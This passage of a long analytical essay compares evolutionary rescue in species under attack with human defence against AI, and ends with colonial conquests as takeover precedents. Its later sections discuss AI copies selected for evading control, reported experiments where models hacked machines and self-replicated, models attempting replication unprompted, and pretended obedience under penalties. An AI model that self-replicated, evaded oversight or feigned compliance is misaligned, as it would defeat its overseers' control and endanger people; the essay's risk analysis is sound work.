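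Take u = 0.00001 and s = 0.1:

| Starting population (N) | Decline per generation (d) | Resistant mutants expected | Chance of rescue (P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 1 | 18% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 4% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 100 | Almost certain |

A faster decline makes rescue less likely because fewer individuals are born before extinction, and each birth could produce the right mutation. Since more births happen early, while the population is still large, a rescuing mutation usually arises early if it arises at all. When d is 0.1, about half of all rescuing mutations arise in the first seven generations.

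The mutation rate in the table is high. Orr and Unckless's examples use one in a million or less, and at one in a million the 18% drops to 2%. But the formula is for organisms such as bacteria that carry one copy of each gene. Most animals and plants carry two, which has the same effect as doubling N and would raise the 18% to 33%.

### What the formula leaves out

The most important omission is resistance that some individuals already have. If k individuals are resistant when the attacker arrives, k replaces Nu/d in the formula. With s at 0.1, 15 resistant individuals are enough for a 95% chance of rescue. That is 0.15% of a population of 10,000, so a biologist who tested a few hundred animals could easily miss them. *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue* (Orr and Unckless, 2014) shows that existing resistance is the likelier source of rescue whenever its initial frequency is above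 u/d, which is one individual in 10,000 in the first row of the table.

Defenders don't always have some resistance already. According to *Evolutionary rescue in resistance to pesticides*, pests usually have none before farmers first use a pesticide, and they survive because they are so numerous and breed so fast.

The formula also assumes that one mutation is enough for resistance, but resistance may need small changes in many genes, which the 1995 model covers. The formula doesn't include a critical size either, so it allows a population to recover from a single survivor, which is too optimistic for animals that have to find a mate.

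The effect of crowding is less clear. Bell (2017), in *Evolutionary Rescue*, argues that survivors of a crash often breed faster because they have more food and space, which should make rescue more likely. But when Orr and Unckless simulated two kinds of crowding, rescue became less likely, because most mutations arise early, while the population is still crowded and a new line has little room to grow.

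Finally, the formula treats d as constant, but the pressure from an attacker can change. The snakes on Guam multiplied for decades, so the pressure on the birds kept rising. An attacker can also become milder.

### Rescue in the wild

Biologists have often seen the U-shaped curve in laboratory microbes. It is harder to show in the wild, because researchers have to measure a decline, show that the population evolved during it, and link the recovery to that evolution. *Evolutionary rescue during extreme drought*, by Anstett, Anstett and colleagues, does all three for the scarlet monkeyflower, a western North American wildflower threatened by California's drought of 2012 to 2015.

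UBC's *Wild plants can rapidly evolve to rescue themselves from climate change* (2026) describes 19 plant populations, 15 of which were on course to decline during a drought. Afterwards, 14 of the 19 were growing, while three had disappeared from the monitored sites. Among the populations with enough genetic data, those that had evolved most towards drought-adapted gene variants grew fastest after the drought. Milder weather after the drought did not explain which populations recovered. The article presents this as the first case of evolutionary rescue in the wild. There are older candidates, but few connect genetic change to population growth so directly.

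A drought ends and doesn't evolve. Introduced predators, poisons and diseases are a harder test.

### Snakes, lizards and cane toads

People brought cane toads to Australia in 1935. The toads are extremely poisonous, and the native predators that eat them had no experience of their toxin. *Evolution and impact of invasive species*, a thesis on toads and snakes, used the snakes' diets and ranges to find that 49 Australian snake species were potentially at risk.

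The red-bellied black snake has changed in at least three ways where cane toads live. *Evolution caused by cane toads* (Cane Toads in Oz) describes tests on captive snakes. About half of those from toad-free areas seized a toad, and usually died. Snakes from areas with toads refused to eat them. They also tolerated the poison better, and their heads were smaller for their body size, so they could not swallow the largest and most dangerous toads.

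Learning could in principle explain why the snakes refuse toads, but a snake that usually dies from eating its first toad has little chance to learn, and learning can't explain the smaller heads. Another snake, the keelback, was well placed to adapt from the start. Phillips (2004) found that its resistance to the toxin was highly heritable and had no detectable disadvantage, so selection could increase it quickly.

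Some large monitor lizards have done much worse. Pettit, Crowther and colleagues (2021), in *Divergent long-term impacts of lethally toxic cane toads*, counted two species at 45 sites that toads had reached at different times. The yellow-spotted monitor's numbers collapsed when toads arrived and showed no sign of recovery at most sites, even though toads had been at some of them for up to 80 years. The lace monitor was largely unaffected, possibly because it had more alternative food.

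The Australian monitors' ancestors were resistant, but the lineage apparently lost its resistance after reaching a continent without toads, which suggests that resistance was a disadvantage there. Discover Magazine reports that changes to only two amino acids separate the vulnerable Australian monitors from their resistant relatives in Africa and Asia. Even so, eighty years have not been enough to restore resistance at most sites. If a lizard needs both changes before it gains much protection, the effective mutation rate for resistance is tiny.

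### Hawaiian birds and malaria

Honeycreepers are small forest birds that evolved in Hawaii, where there were no mosquitoes. Ships brought the southern house mosquito in 1826, and avian malaria was spreading by the first half of the 20th century. About 17 of the more than 50 known species survive. Habitat loss and introduced predators also caused many of these extinctions, and some happened before malaria arrived.

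The ʻiʻiwi is still extremely vulnerable to avian malaria. In one experiment in the 1990s, nine out of ten birds died after each was bitten once by an infected mosquito. The species survives mainly in high mountain forests, which are too cool for the parasite and its mosquitoes to do well.

The Hawaiʻi ʻamakihi has recovered in the lowlands. When Bethany Woodworth and colleagues surveyed the slopes of Mauna Loa in 2002, it made up between a quarter and a half of all the birds in three lowland forests, and it was more common there than in the disease-free forests higher up. Blood tests showed that 55% to 83% of the lowland ʻamakihi had been infected with malaria, but most had only mild, long-lasting infections. They had probably evolved to survive the disease within a century or so of its arrival.

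Related species facing the same parasite on the same islands have had very different results. One possible reason is that ʻiʻiwi fly long distances to find flowers, so birds from the mountains keep mixing with the few that survive lower down. A single forecast for Hawaiian honeycreepers as a group would have been wrong for at least one of these two species.

### Rabbits and a virus that changed too

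Rabbits are an introduced pest in Australia, but against myxomatosis they are the defenders. Scientists released the myxoma virus, which causes the disease, in 1950, and the original strain killed over 99% of the rabbits it infected. By common estimates, the population fell from about 600 million to about 100 million in two years.

The virus and the rabbits then both evolved. Mosquitoes and other biting insects carry the virus from one rabbit to the next, and they have little time to pick it up from a rabbit that dies within days. Within a few years, somewhat milder strains had largely replaced the original one, though many of these still killed most of the rabbits they infected.

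To test whether the rabbits had changed as well, Frank Fenner's group caught young wild ones near Lake Urana in New South Wales and infected them with the same laboratory strain of the virus each time. It killed about 90% of rabbits from a population that had never had the disease, but fewer than a third of those whose ancestors had lived through seven epidemics. In 2019 Joel Alves and colleagues compared modern rabbits with museum specimens from Australia, Britain and France. Many of the same gene variants had become more common in all three countries, so much of the resistance must have come from genetic variation the rabbits already had.

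The rabbits were lucky that there were so many of them. A disease that kills 99% of 600 million animals still leaves 6 million to breed. They were also lucky that a milder virus spread better, which a forecaster can't count on. Some strains from the 1990s were again extremely lethal to laboratory rabbits with no inherited resistance.

### The chestnuts that ran out of time

The American chestnut also had a large population, but that did not save it. In 1904 a forester in New York noticed trees dying from what turned out to be an Asian fungus. By about 1950 the fungus had killed most of the estimated 4 billion chestnuts in the eastern United States. Bell reports that the species seems to have evolved no resistance, though milder strains of the fungus may have spread in some places.

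With the values used earlier, the formula wrongly predicts that a population of 4 billion American chestnuts would almost certainly be rescued, because at least one of those values is badly wrong here. Chinese chestnuts, which evolved with the fungus, appear to owe their resistance to many genes, so perhaps no single mutation could have saved an American tree. In that case u is practically zero, and rescue is unlikely even with 4 billion trees.

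Fifty years was also a short time for a tree that can live for centuries to adapt. The fungus does not kill the roots, so many old stumps still send up shoots, but it usually kills the shoots before they produce seed. The species survives, but it has almost stopped reproducing, and without new generations it can hardly evolve.

Bell attributes the poor record of forest trees against introduced diseases to their long generations. Animals with short generations have sometimes done much better. Young rainbow trout became much less susceptible to an introduced parasite in four or five generations. In Hawaii, where a parasitic fly finds male crickets by their song, a mutation that silences the males spread within 20 generations.

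Successes like these are easy to overcount, because a species that recovers is still there to study. Bell judges that, overall, populations under severe stress from human activity fail much more often than they succeed. He also finds that insecticide resistance spread from a few cases in the mid-1940s to about 500 insect species by the mid-1980s. Yet there is little or no evidence that pests evolve resistance to the predators and parasites that people release against them. It is apparently much easier to evolve a way to survive a chemical than an animal that hunts.

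### Does resistance to invasive plants grow with time?

Single cases can't show how fast defenders usually adapt. *Dynamics of biotic resistance to plant invasions* (Sheppard, Brian and colleagues, 2026) pooled 240 experiments on how strongly native species hold back introduced plants, an effect ecologists call biotic resistance. Most of the experiments compared an introduced plant's growth, survival or seed production with and without native competitors or plant-eaters. On average, the natives substantially reduced the introduced plants' performance (Hedges' g = −0.77).

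The species in the experiments had been in their new regions for 6 to 523 years. Resistance was weaker against plants that had been there longer, up to about 200 years, and stronger again beyond that. To explain this, Sheppard and colleagues extended the fox-and-rabbit equations to allow for evolution, with the introduced plants as prey and native plant-eaters as predators. In the simulations, the fastest-growing invaders take over first. The native enemies start out rare, and the types best at attacking the invader need time to multiply.

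The model shows that such a delay could happen, but the evidence that it does is weak. The rise after 200 years was only borderline statistically significant. The experiments also compared different species that had arrived at different times, instead of following the same invasion for centuries. Plants introduced in 1650 may differ in other ways from those introduced in 1950.

Other evidence gives less reason to expect invaders to weaken. *Effect of residence time on trait evolution in invasive plants* (2024) pooled studies of how invaders change after they arrive. Most traits changed in no consistent direction, but growth increased with time, contrary to the paper's hypothesis that older populations would be less vigorous. The dominance of these plants may therefore not decline.

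Native enemies often find introduced plants. Leipzig University (2025) reports that the longer an introduced plant has grown in Europe, and the more widely it has spread, the more kinds of leaf miners, gall midges and aphids use it. But more enemies don't necessarily mean an effective defence. *When the novelty wears off*, which also makes the spillover argument, points out that invaders can stay dominant by growing fast despite the damage. *Exotic plants accumulate and share herbivores yet dominate communities* describes an experiment in which plant-eaters cut the total mass of the introduced plants by 30%, but those plants still dominated. The native plants lost no mass, so the experiment offers little support for the spillover argument.

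We should therefore expect native communities to respond to an invader, but not to reverse the invasion soon enough to help. Defenders disappearing as fast as Guam's birds did would also be gone long before two centuries had passed.

### Comparing two times

The fifth check compares the time until the defenders' losses become irreversible with the time until they have an effective response. *Positive interactions within and between populations decrease the likelihood of evolutionary rescue* makes nearly the same comparison for microbes that depend on one another. It subtracts the time that resistant mutants need to multiply from the time that the original population takes to fall to its critical size. If the result is zero or negative, a mutation that arises after the stress begins comes too late, however high the mutation rate.

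Suppose that a population of 10,000 animals cannot recover if it falls below 100, and that 15 of the animals are resistant and increase by 10% per generation. The resistant animals will reach 100 after about 20 generations. If the others decline by 10% per generation, they take about 44 generations to fall to 100, so the population adapts in time. If they decline by half per generation, they take fewer than seven generations, and the population would need to start with more than 50 resistant animals to adapt in time.

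Irreversible loss can come well before extinction, as it did for chestnuts that sprout but rarely set seed. Resistance also has to be common and strong enough to stop the decline, so the first resistant individual is not yet an effective response. Similarly, a software maker would have to count the time users take to install a fix as well as the time it takes to write one.

Four things shorten the time to a response.

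The first factor is population size, because a large population is more likely to contain resistant individuals already and produces more new ones. The same applies to germs we are trying to kill. Resistance to antibiotics is nearly universal, while resistance to vaccines is rare, and Bell attributes this difference mainly to numbers. Antibiotic treatment starts when a patient already has many bacteria, whereas a vaccinated body attacks an infection when there are only a few germs.

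Variety helps even when population size is the same. *Evolutionary rescue in populations of Pseudomonas fluorescens across an antibiotic gradient* reports that, among bacterial populations that began at the same size, the more diverse ones survived a lethal antibiotic more often. But the variety has to be in the right genes. Overall genetic diversity did not predict which of the monkeyflower populations would recover, while diversity in genes linked to climate predicted it only weakly.

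Earlier exposure to a threat can help defenders adapt in time. Bell describes an experiment in which very few populations of *E. coli* survived a sudden high dose of an antibiotic, but most survived when the dose rose slowly, because mutations that helped at low doses made later mutations possible. Earlier exposure to salt also helped baker's yeast survive a lethal concentration, but it didn't help a closely related wild yeast. Protection can also disappear once the threat has gone, as it did in the monitor lizards.

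Refuges keep some defenders alive while resistance spreads, and can supply resistant migrants to places that lack them. In yeast, letting 5% of each population move between sites in every growth cycle roughly doubled the number of rescues. But a refuge can slow adaptation, since defenders that never meet the attacker are under no pressure to evolve resistance. The mountain forests have kept the ʻiʻiwi alive, but it has not become resistant to malaria, and mosquitoes are moving uphill as the climate warms.

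## Deciding what carries over from species to people and AI systems

A check that works for introduced species may fail for AI, because people build, sell and run AI systems and pay for their electricity, whereas the birds on Guam had no part in creating the snake. Several writers have still compared AI with an invasive species, some more carefully than others.

### Who makes the comparison

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that evolution can happen without genes, as long as individuals differ, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread more than others. AI systems meet all three conditions, because developers build many kinds, base new ones on old ones and copy whatever succeeds. Hendrycks expects competition between companies, and between armies, to favour systems that deceive people, gain influence and are hard to switch off. Natural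 selection would then produce "AIs that act as an invasive species".

The three conditions show that some kinds of AI will become more common than others, but not which kinds. Customers also choose systems because they are useful and obedient. The argument therefore depends on whether selfish systems spread better.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) makes the same comparison and adds that people's only advantage over AI is that they make the first moves. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) specifies that the invader is more like an introduced competitor than a predator, because developers design AI to do what people do, whereas predators and prey live in different ways.

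Introduced plants have exterminated very few native ones, probably because some places don't suit the newcomer and the outcompeted plants survive there. People would have no such refuge if an AI did every job better and more cheaply than they could. But people who lose their jobs do not die out unless they also lose the food, land and energy they live on.

### Breeding and escape

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels made a more careful case in *PNAS* in April 2026. They wrote about "evolvable AI", meaning systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. Their abstract, which The Living Library reprints, distinguishes two scenarios. In the "breeder" scenario, people decide which systems to copy, as farmers do with cattle. In the "ecosystem" scenario, systems copy themselves in an open environment, and those that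 copy themselves best become common.

Researchers have already seen the second kind of evolution in confinement. In Tierra, pieces of code copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. The philosopher Maarten Boudry writes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that the results included parasites and parasites of those parasites.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think breeding could fail too, because developers select AI for intelligence, which helps a system get past the people controlling it. Farmers selected cows for traits such as milk yield, which don't help a cow escape. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* also reports their claim that any imperfect control will select most strongly for traits that enable escape, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

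The claim is right about the direction of selection, which favours copies that are better at hiding. Suppose a million copies of a rogue program are running, and 100 of them are better at hiding. Each sweep by defenders removes 99% of the ordinary copies and half of the hiders. After three sweeps, about one ordinary copy and 12 or 13 hiders remain, so the hiders have gone from one in 10,000 copies to more than 90%.

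Yet the sweeps have cut the population from a million to about 14. If the sweeps continue, the hiders will die out too unless their number at least doubles between sweeps. Imperfect control can therefore work, but only if it removes copies faster than the best survivors can replace themselves.

This is evolutionary rescue with the roles reversed, because people apply the stress and the AI has to adapt in time. With the values used earlier for mutation and growth, copies that halve in number each generation have a 0.4% chance of rescue if they start at 1,000 and a 98% chance if they start at a million. Acting early, while there are few copies, therefore makes rescue much less likely. But the formula assumes that resistance arises by accident, and a system that could work out why its copies were disappearing might find a way round the defence much sooner.

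### Domesticated or feral

In July 2026, *PNAS* published Boudry's reply, which he explains in *What Does AI Want?* was a shorter version of his essay. He argued that today's AI is domesticated, not feral, because people still decide which systems to copy and which to discard. Some of those people are criminals or careless hobbyists, but selection by many breeders with different aims is still not blind. Thousands of separate breeders produced the many kinds of dog. Intelligence by itself also doesn't make a system want to escape. Chess programs now play far better than any grandmaster and are no harder to control.

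Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that breeders can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They are right that tests can miss rare failures, since a system that behaves well in 1,000 independent tests could still fail about 0.3% of the time, or 3,000 times in a million uses. Boudry responds that dog breeders also judged by behaviour and appearance, without knowing any genetics. But a dog breeder's mistake affects one litter at a time, whereas a flaw in an AI model is present in every copy.

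Müller and colleagues also disagree with Boudry about deception. They think it gives AI systems leverage over people, which could help the systems gain the ability to reproduce. Boudry thinks language models only imitate deceptive people, because nothing about a model's future depends on whether the deception works. If he is right, we have less reason to expect a model to pursue power, but we would still have trouble trusting its test results.

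Boudry argues less convincingly that even feral AI would probably lead to an arms race without a permanent winner, because parasites rarely exterminate their hosts and predators rarely kill all their prey. That is true of most long-standing rivals, but the snake on Guam and the chestnut fungus were newcomers. Boudry accepts that people exterminated many large animals, and replies that feral AIs would have to compete with tame ones. This competition may protect us, but that depends on how strong the tame AIs are, and the usual behaviour of parasites is not evidence of their strength.

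The two sides are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. *The Selfish Machine*, an earlier paper by Boudry and Simon Friederich, accepts that superintelligent AIs could gravely endanger society if they went feral. Boudry also supports a ban on releasing AI agents that copy themselves. Animals and plants show that going feral is possible but not easy. According to *Getting Back to Nature*, domestication can leave an organism less able to thrive in the wild, yet some domesticated species have gone feral.

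A dispute about whether AI is "close" to going feral is hard to settle without something to measure. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose five things to look for:

- The system can start new copies or instances of itself.
- Changes to its instructions, memory or code persist in later versions.
- It has some way to produce variations, such as rewriting its own tools.
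- Something rewards some variants over others.
- It can reach outside resources, such as rented computers.

Many systems have some of these properties. The danger comes when one system has all of them and people no longer decide which variants survive.

### How far AI could copy itself in 2026

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an AI agent deploying a complete working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. In May 2026 the research group Palisade reported that AI models could do this after breaking into the other machine themselves. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, give these success rates, leaving out runs in which the model refused:

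| Model that carried out the attack | Release | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

These four models had no access to their own weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so they installed a copy of a different, freely available model. A small open model, Qwen3.6-27B, did copy itself in 33% of runs. In one demonstration it spread from a machine in Canada to three others in under three hours, with no human help after the first instruction.

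But the researchers told the models to replicate and gave them the address of each target. They built the targets with a simple flaw and no other defences. Each target also had a powerful graphics processor, which few machines on the internet have. Air and colleagues think that finding suitable machines would probably be the main obstacle outside the experiment. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, outside experts said that copying such large files would create suspicious traffic, and that criminals using AI were the more immediate worry.

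Whether models would try this without instructions is a separate question. Air and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute, which had seen no spontaneous attempts by late 2025, although measured ability had risen from 5% to 60% in two years. They also cite *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when given access to a group of computers and a task that put them under pressure. The paper warns that ability alone does not indicate risk, since models with identical success rates can behave very differently.

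Müller and colleagues overstate the evidence when they call the copying in Palisade's tests "unauthorized". The tests show that models had most of the skills they would need for unauthorized copying. Later models are presumably better at it.

Making one copy is also not enough to start an invasion. In Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, a population of agents grows only if

κp > μ

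where p is the chance that an attempt to add agents succeeds, κ is the number of new agents per existing agent after a success, and μ is the share of agents lost in the same period. Suppose κ is 2 and μ is 0.4. The population then grows only if attempts succeed more than 20% of the time.

If agents work together, their chance of success, p, may rise with their number. Ten agents that succeed 10% of the time add 0.2 agents per existing agent each period and lose 0.4, so they die out. A thousand that succeed 30% of the time add 0.6 and lose 0.4, so they increase by 20% per period, even though each agent is no more capable than before. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, in which a population declines if it is below a certain size. A safe result with ten agents is therefore little evidence that a thousand would be safe, and Crawley and Tanaka recommend testing larger and larger groups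 in controlled conditions. They don't offer the model as a quantitative prediction, and its simplest version assumes that agents never run short of computers to take over.

### What people have that birds lacked

People have an advantage over an evolving species because they can prepare for an attacker that nobody has met, whereas a species can evolve resistance only once the attacker has started killing it. People can also change their tactics within a lifetime. *Synthetic Counteradaptation* (Frisch, Kay and Moreira Tomei, 2025) describes how researchers used an AI to find a weakness in Go programs that outplay humans, then taught amateurs to beat those programs.

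But knowing the kind of danger is often not enough. Müller and colleagues say that scientists knew all the conceivable routes to a disease like COVID-19 beforehand, and that stricter rules could have constrained those routes. Boudry doubts this and recalls that many epidemiologists thought influenza was the most likely threat. A capable AI could also anticipate the defence. Hendrycks contrasts this with radiation from a nuclear accident, which may spread but doesn't plan ways around a barrier.

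People can also copy the attacker's capability, which the birds on Guam could not do. Hendrycks suggests that many AIs could work together to restrain any AI that seeks too much power, but admits that this fails if one is stronger than all the rest combined, or if they collude against people. Copying helps the defenders only if they get the capability in time and can trust it.

People also have the advantage of being able to restrict or withdraw a capability, at least for a while. A company can delay a release or switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall weights that thousands of strangers have downloaded. In *Engineering and Responsibility*, Bryson (2025) objects to biological metaphors for engineered systems because engineers are responsible for what they build, while nobody is responsible for true evolution. This is a good reason not to describe the release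 of an AI as an accident, like a species arriving in a ship's cargo.

AI's dependence on people is a fourth advantage. In 1863 the writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines would need people and so would treat them kindly. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) tests this idea with a model. Copies of the same AI share weights and infrastructure, so they can all fail at once. If people prefer to restore the systems that have helped them, helpful systems are more likely to recover from such a failure, and selection can favour helpfulness even though it slows the AI's growth.

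This protection holds only if people can tell helpful systems from harmful ones and AI can't do most of the restoring itself. If AI can't restore itself at all, a shrinking human population also weakens it, so in the model it cannot drive human numbers to zero. The same correction saves the rabbits from the foxes. An AI that can maintain itself lacks this check, like a snake with plenty of lizards to eat.

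A fox needs a large population of rabbits, but an AI that depends on people might need only those who run power stations and chip factories. Its dependence could therefore prevent human extinction but still leave most people permanently subdued, which would also break the balance.

Attempts to control AI can also backfire. Lo and Zhao find that weak penalties don't discourage harmful behaviour, while very strong ones can make evasion or pretended obedience more rewarding than real obedience. Good behaviour that rests only on penalties tends to disappear once people lift them.

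### What AI has that snakes lacked

Speed favours the attacker. Hendrycks points out that evolution depends on the number of generations, and that many AI generations could fit into minutes. AI could also change by design rather than by random mutation. In Palisade's tests, each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make. Companies took a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion. At one copy an hour, a chain could reach 240 machines in that time if every attempt succeeded. But fast copying does not amount to fast adaptation, since identical copies have no new defences and a method that stops one should stop them all.

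Discoveries can also spread across copies of an AI system at once, whereas a snake that learned to climb a lamp post could not teach every other snake on the island. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this spread to bacteria picking up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria. During the July 2026 intrusion into the company Hugging Face, AI agents shared security flaws on a message board. Defenders can also send one fix to millions of machines, so sharing favours whichever side does it faster. It usually helps the attacker more at first, because a working attack is useful immediately, while a fix protects only those who install it.

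The worst difference for the defenders is that a human or AI attacker may deliberately look for refuges. In the earlier model of Guam with 30 snakes, the birds survived only because half of them were out of reach. If the snakes had searched the refuges as thoroughly as everywhere else, the birds would have died out. Rarity would not have saved them either, because a hunter trying to kill every bird keeps looking when few are left.

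Few attackers want to reach every last victim. A criminal who wants money, for example, has little reason to pursue the last well-defended one. People can also hide refuges, guard them and build new ones. Forecasters should count a refuge as protection against an indifferent attacker, but assess how well it would withstand a determined one.

### What survives of the five checks

Four of the five checks are still useful, though two of those need new wording.

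| Check | For people and AI |
|---|---|
| How often do newcomers do lasting damage? | Replace the counts of species with counts of similar attacks, diseases or technologies |
| Are the defenders naive? | Keep it: test existing defences against the new attacker, and repeat the test when its tactics change |
| Does the attacker depend on its victims? | Ask which people it needs, how many of them, and for how long |
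| Is the new weapon the cause? | Keep it unchanged |
| Can the defenders adapt in time? | Count the time to notice the threat and to build and install a defence, and allow for an attacker that also adapts |

Anyone using the last check should measure time from when a capability first appears in tests, since people can respond before the first losses. They should also ask who controls the copying of AI systems, because many of the differences between AI and a species depend on it. While people decide which systems run, they can withdraw a dangerous one. Once systems spread by themselves, what biologists have learned from pests and diseases becomes much more relevant.

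Ecology can also suggest what to measure. *The ecology of AI risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of AI risk from ecological models. But we can't infer from the selfishness of many species that AI will be selfish, or from the survival of most hosts of parasites that people will survive. Both inferences assume that AI behaves like a species in these respects, which is what is in dispute.

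The comparison also can't give a probability of human extinction. Applying the 0.6% chance that an established newcomer exterminates a native species gives 0.6% if AI as a whole counts as one newcomer, but about 45% if each of 100 AI models counts separately. Biology gives no reason to prefer either count. The 0.6% also includes purely local extinctions, whereas people live on every continent. People can also see the newcomer being built.

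## Comparing with past shocks to human defences

For the first check, the obvious comparison for AI is the history of new weapons and tools in human conflicts. Tabarrok (2023) finds this history reassuring. In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, he argues that even technological revolutions have rarely changed the balance much, so anyone who expects AI to do so needs strong evidence.

### The case for stability

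Tabarrok's main evidence is a graph of war deaths per head of world population from 1400 to 2013. The rate swings widely from year to year but has almost no long-run trend. It was about the same in 1640, when armies fought with swords and horses, as in 1940, when they had tanks and aircraft. No later technology pushed it far outside its range between 1400 and 1650.

Tabarrok's second example is computer security. Computing power has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet no major country has gained a decisive advantage, and viruses still threaten only a small part of the online economy. He gives no figures for losses, only for the US military's cybersecurity budget, which grew by about 4% a year from 1980 to 2020, or nearly fivefold. He considers this normal for a growing economy that was moving online.

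His tentative explanation is that most attackers must also defend. An invader has to hold the land it takes, and hackers have to protect their own computers. A technology that makes attacks easier therefore also makes the attacker more vulnerable.

### Losses from computer crime

Losses from internet crime don't look stable. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts reported US losses at $17.8 million in 2001, $4.2 billion in 2020 and $20.9 billion in 2025. They grew by about 34% a year for 24 years. More people now report such crimes, but the average loss per complaint also rose, from about $360 to $20,700, far more than inflation can explain.

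About 85% of the 2025 losses came from fraud, such as fake investments, in which criminals mostly deceive people instead of breaking into computers, and the total is less than 0.1% of the US economy. Both facts make the losses less alarming, but the figures leave out a lot. The FBI's total of only $32 million for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, usually excludes lost business and repairs, and some victims report no amount.

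Researchers measured the costs of cybercrime in 2012 and again in 2019 and found much the same overall pattern, although smartphones had largely replaced PCs in between. *The Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (Light Blue Touchpaper, 2019) reports that payment fraud had doubled but had fallen slightly as a share of all payments. This supports Tabarrok, at least for those seven years.

But steady losses can hide high defence costs. In slides about the two studies, Clayton (2020), one of the researchers, puts the direct cost of purely online crime at about 10 cents per person and the cost of defending against it at about $100.

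People also decide what to expose to attack. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* points out that we wouldn't have put so many valuable things online if we couldn't mostly defend them. Modern encryption greatly favoured defenders and made online shopping possible. Without it, the internet would be smaller, and losses might still be a small share of what was online. The share lost can therefore stay steady even if the balance changes a lot.

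### What war deaths can measure

War deaths are an even worse measure of the balance. The First World War killed millions partly because trenches and machine guns made defence so strong that neither side could win quickly. A weapon that made conquest easy might lead to short wars with few deaths. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, a 2024 reply by Cullen O'Keefe, adds that a worldwide average cannot measure the balance between two particular rivals.

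The data are also rough. They come from a catalogue by the political scientist Peter Brecke, who calls it unfinished. Our World in Data's *Global death rate in violent political conflicts over the long run* (2023) warns that it is especially incomplete for the distant past and for places outside Europe, where Europeans conquered many societies. If Brecke found no estimate of a conflict's deaths, the graph counts 32, the minimum for inclusion.

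Even perfect data on the world death rate would not show the destruction of a small society. Suppose that in 1500, when the world had roughly 500 million people, an invader killed every member of a people of 50,000 within a year. The balance of offence and defence would have broken completely for that people, but the world rate would rise by only 10 deaths per 100,000, which is well within the normal range.

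O'Keefe similarly argues that a brief advantage is enough if the attacker uses it to eliminate or permanently subdue the other side. It doesn't help the victims if a rival later matches the conqueror. He also notes that the deadliest wars have become deadlier. No conflict before 1600 killed more than 100 people per 100,000 worldwide, but several did in each later century. One reply is that wars used to be local and now involve much of the world at once, so the worldwide death rates of the deadliest wars could rise even if wars were no deadlier for the countries that fought them.

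Tabarrok's evidence shows that new weapons have not made war steadily deadlier for humanity as a whole. But we can learn little from it about whether a particular society will survive a particular attacker, which was the question in Mexico and Peru.

### Mexico, 1519–1521

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec Empire had several million people. Its dominant group, the Mexica, ruled from Tenochtitlan, an island city of more than 200,000. Cortés took the emperor hostage, but the Mexica drove the Spaniards out in the summer of 1520. The Spaniards returned with a much larger army and began what Origins' *The Fall of Tenochtitlan* describes as a brutal 75-day siege. The city surrendered on 13 August 1521, less than 28 months after Cortés landed.

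Horses, steel and gunpowder were all new to the Aztecs. Camilla Townsend's *Burying the White Gods* (2003) explains the Spanish conquest mainly by technology, which in her account includes much more than weapons. Ships and navigation brought the Spaniards and their diseases across the ocean, and printing spread what earlier expeditions had learned.

Townsend also rejects the story that the Mexica took the Spaniards for gods. Cortés never wrote that they did, and the full legend of a returning god appeared only decades later. She argues that the Mexica saw the gap in technology at once and responded intelligently. They were naive at first but learned within months. During the siege, for example, they drove stakes into the lake bed to stop Spanish boats and fixed captured swords to long poles to use against horses.

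Most of the attackers were local allies of the Spanish. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, gives about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 allies in the final assault, so the Spaniards were about 1% of the force. Many of the allies came from Tlaxcala, a long-standing enemy of the Mexica. They supplied food, shelter and local knowledge as well as soldiers. Cortés would probably have died in 1520 if Tlaxcala had refused to take him in after he fled the capital.

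### Peru, 1532–1572

Francisco Pizarro had even fewer men, 168, when he entered the Inca Empire in 1532. An epidemic had already struck, and the emperor Atahualpa had just defeated his brother in a civil war. Pizarro arranged a peaceful meeting with Atahualpa, ambushed his attendants and captured him. He gave orders through his hostage for months before killing him. By the end of 1533 the Spaniards and their local allies held Cuzco, the Inca capital.

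Pizarro's tactics closely resembled those of Cortés, and he had probably learned from them. Atahualpa apparently knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico, although Tenochtitlan had fallen 11 years earlier. The Incas did adapt. Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet ruler, rebelled in 1536. His forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements and began to use captured horses and weapons, but they failed to retake Cuzco. Manco withdrew to the mountains, where an independent Inca state survived until the Spaniards destroyed it in 1572.

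Mexico and Peru also show a limit to Tabarrok's explanation. The Spaniards had to defend themselves in the Americas, but neither empire could send an army to Spain. An attacker has much less to fear from the weapons it introduces if its enemies can't reach its home.

### Precedents for a takeover by AI?

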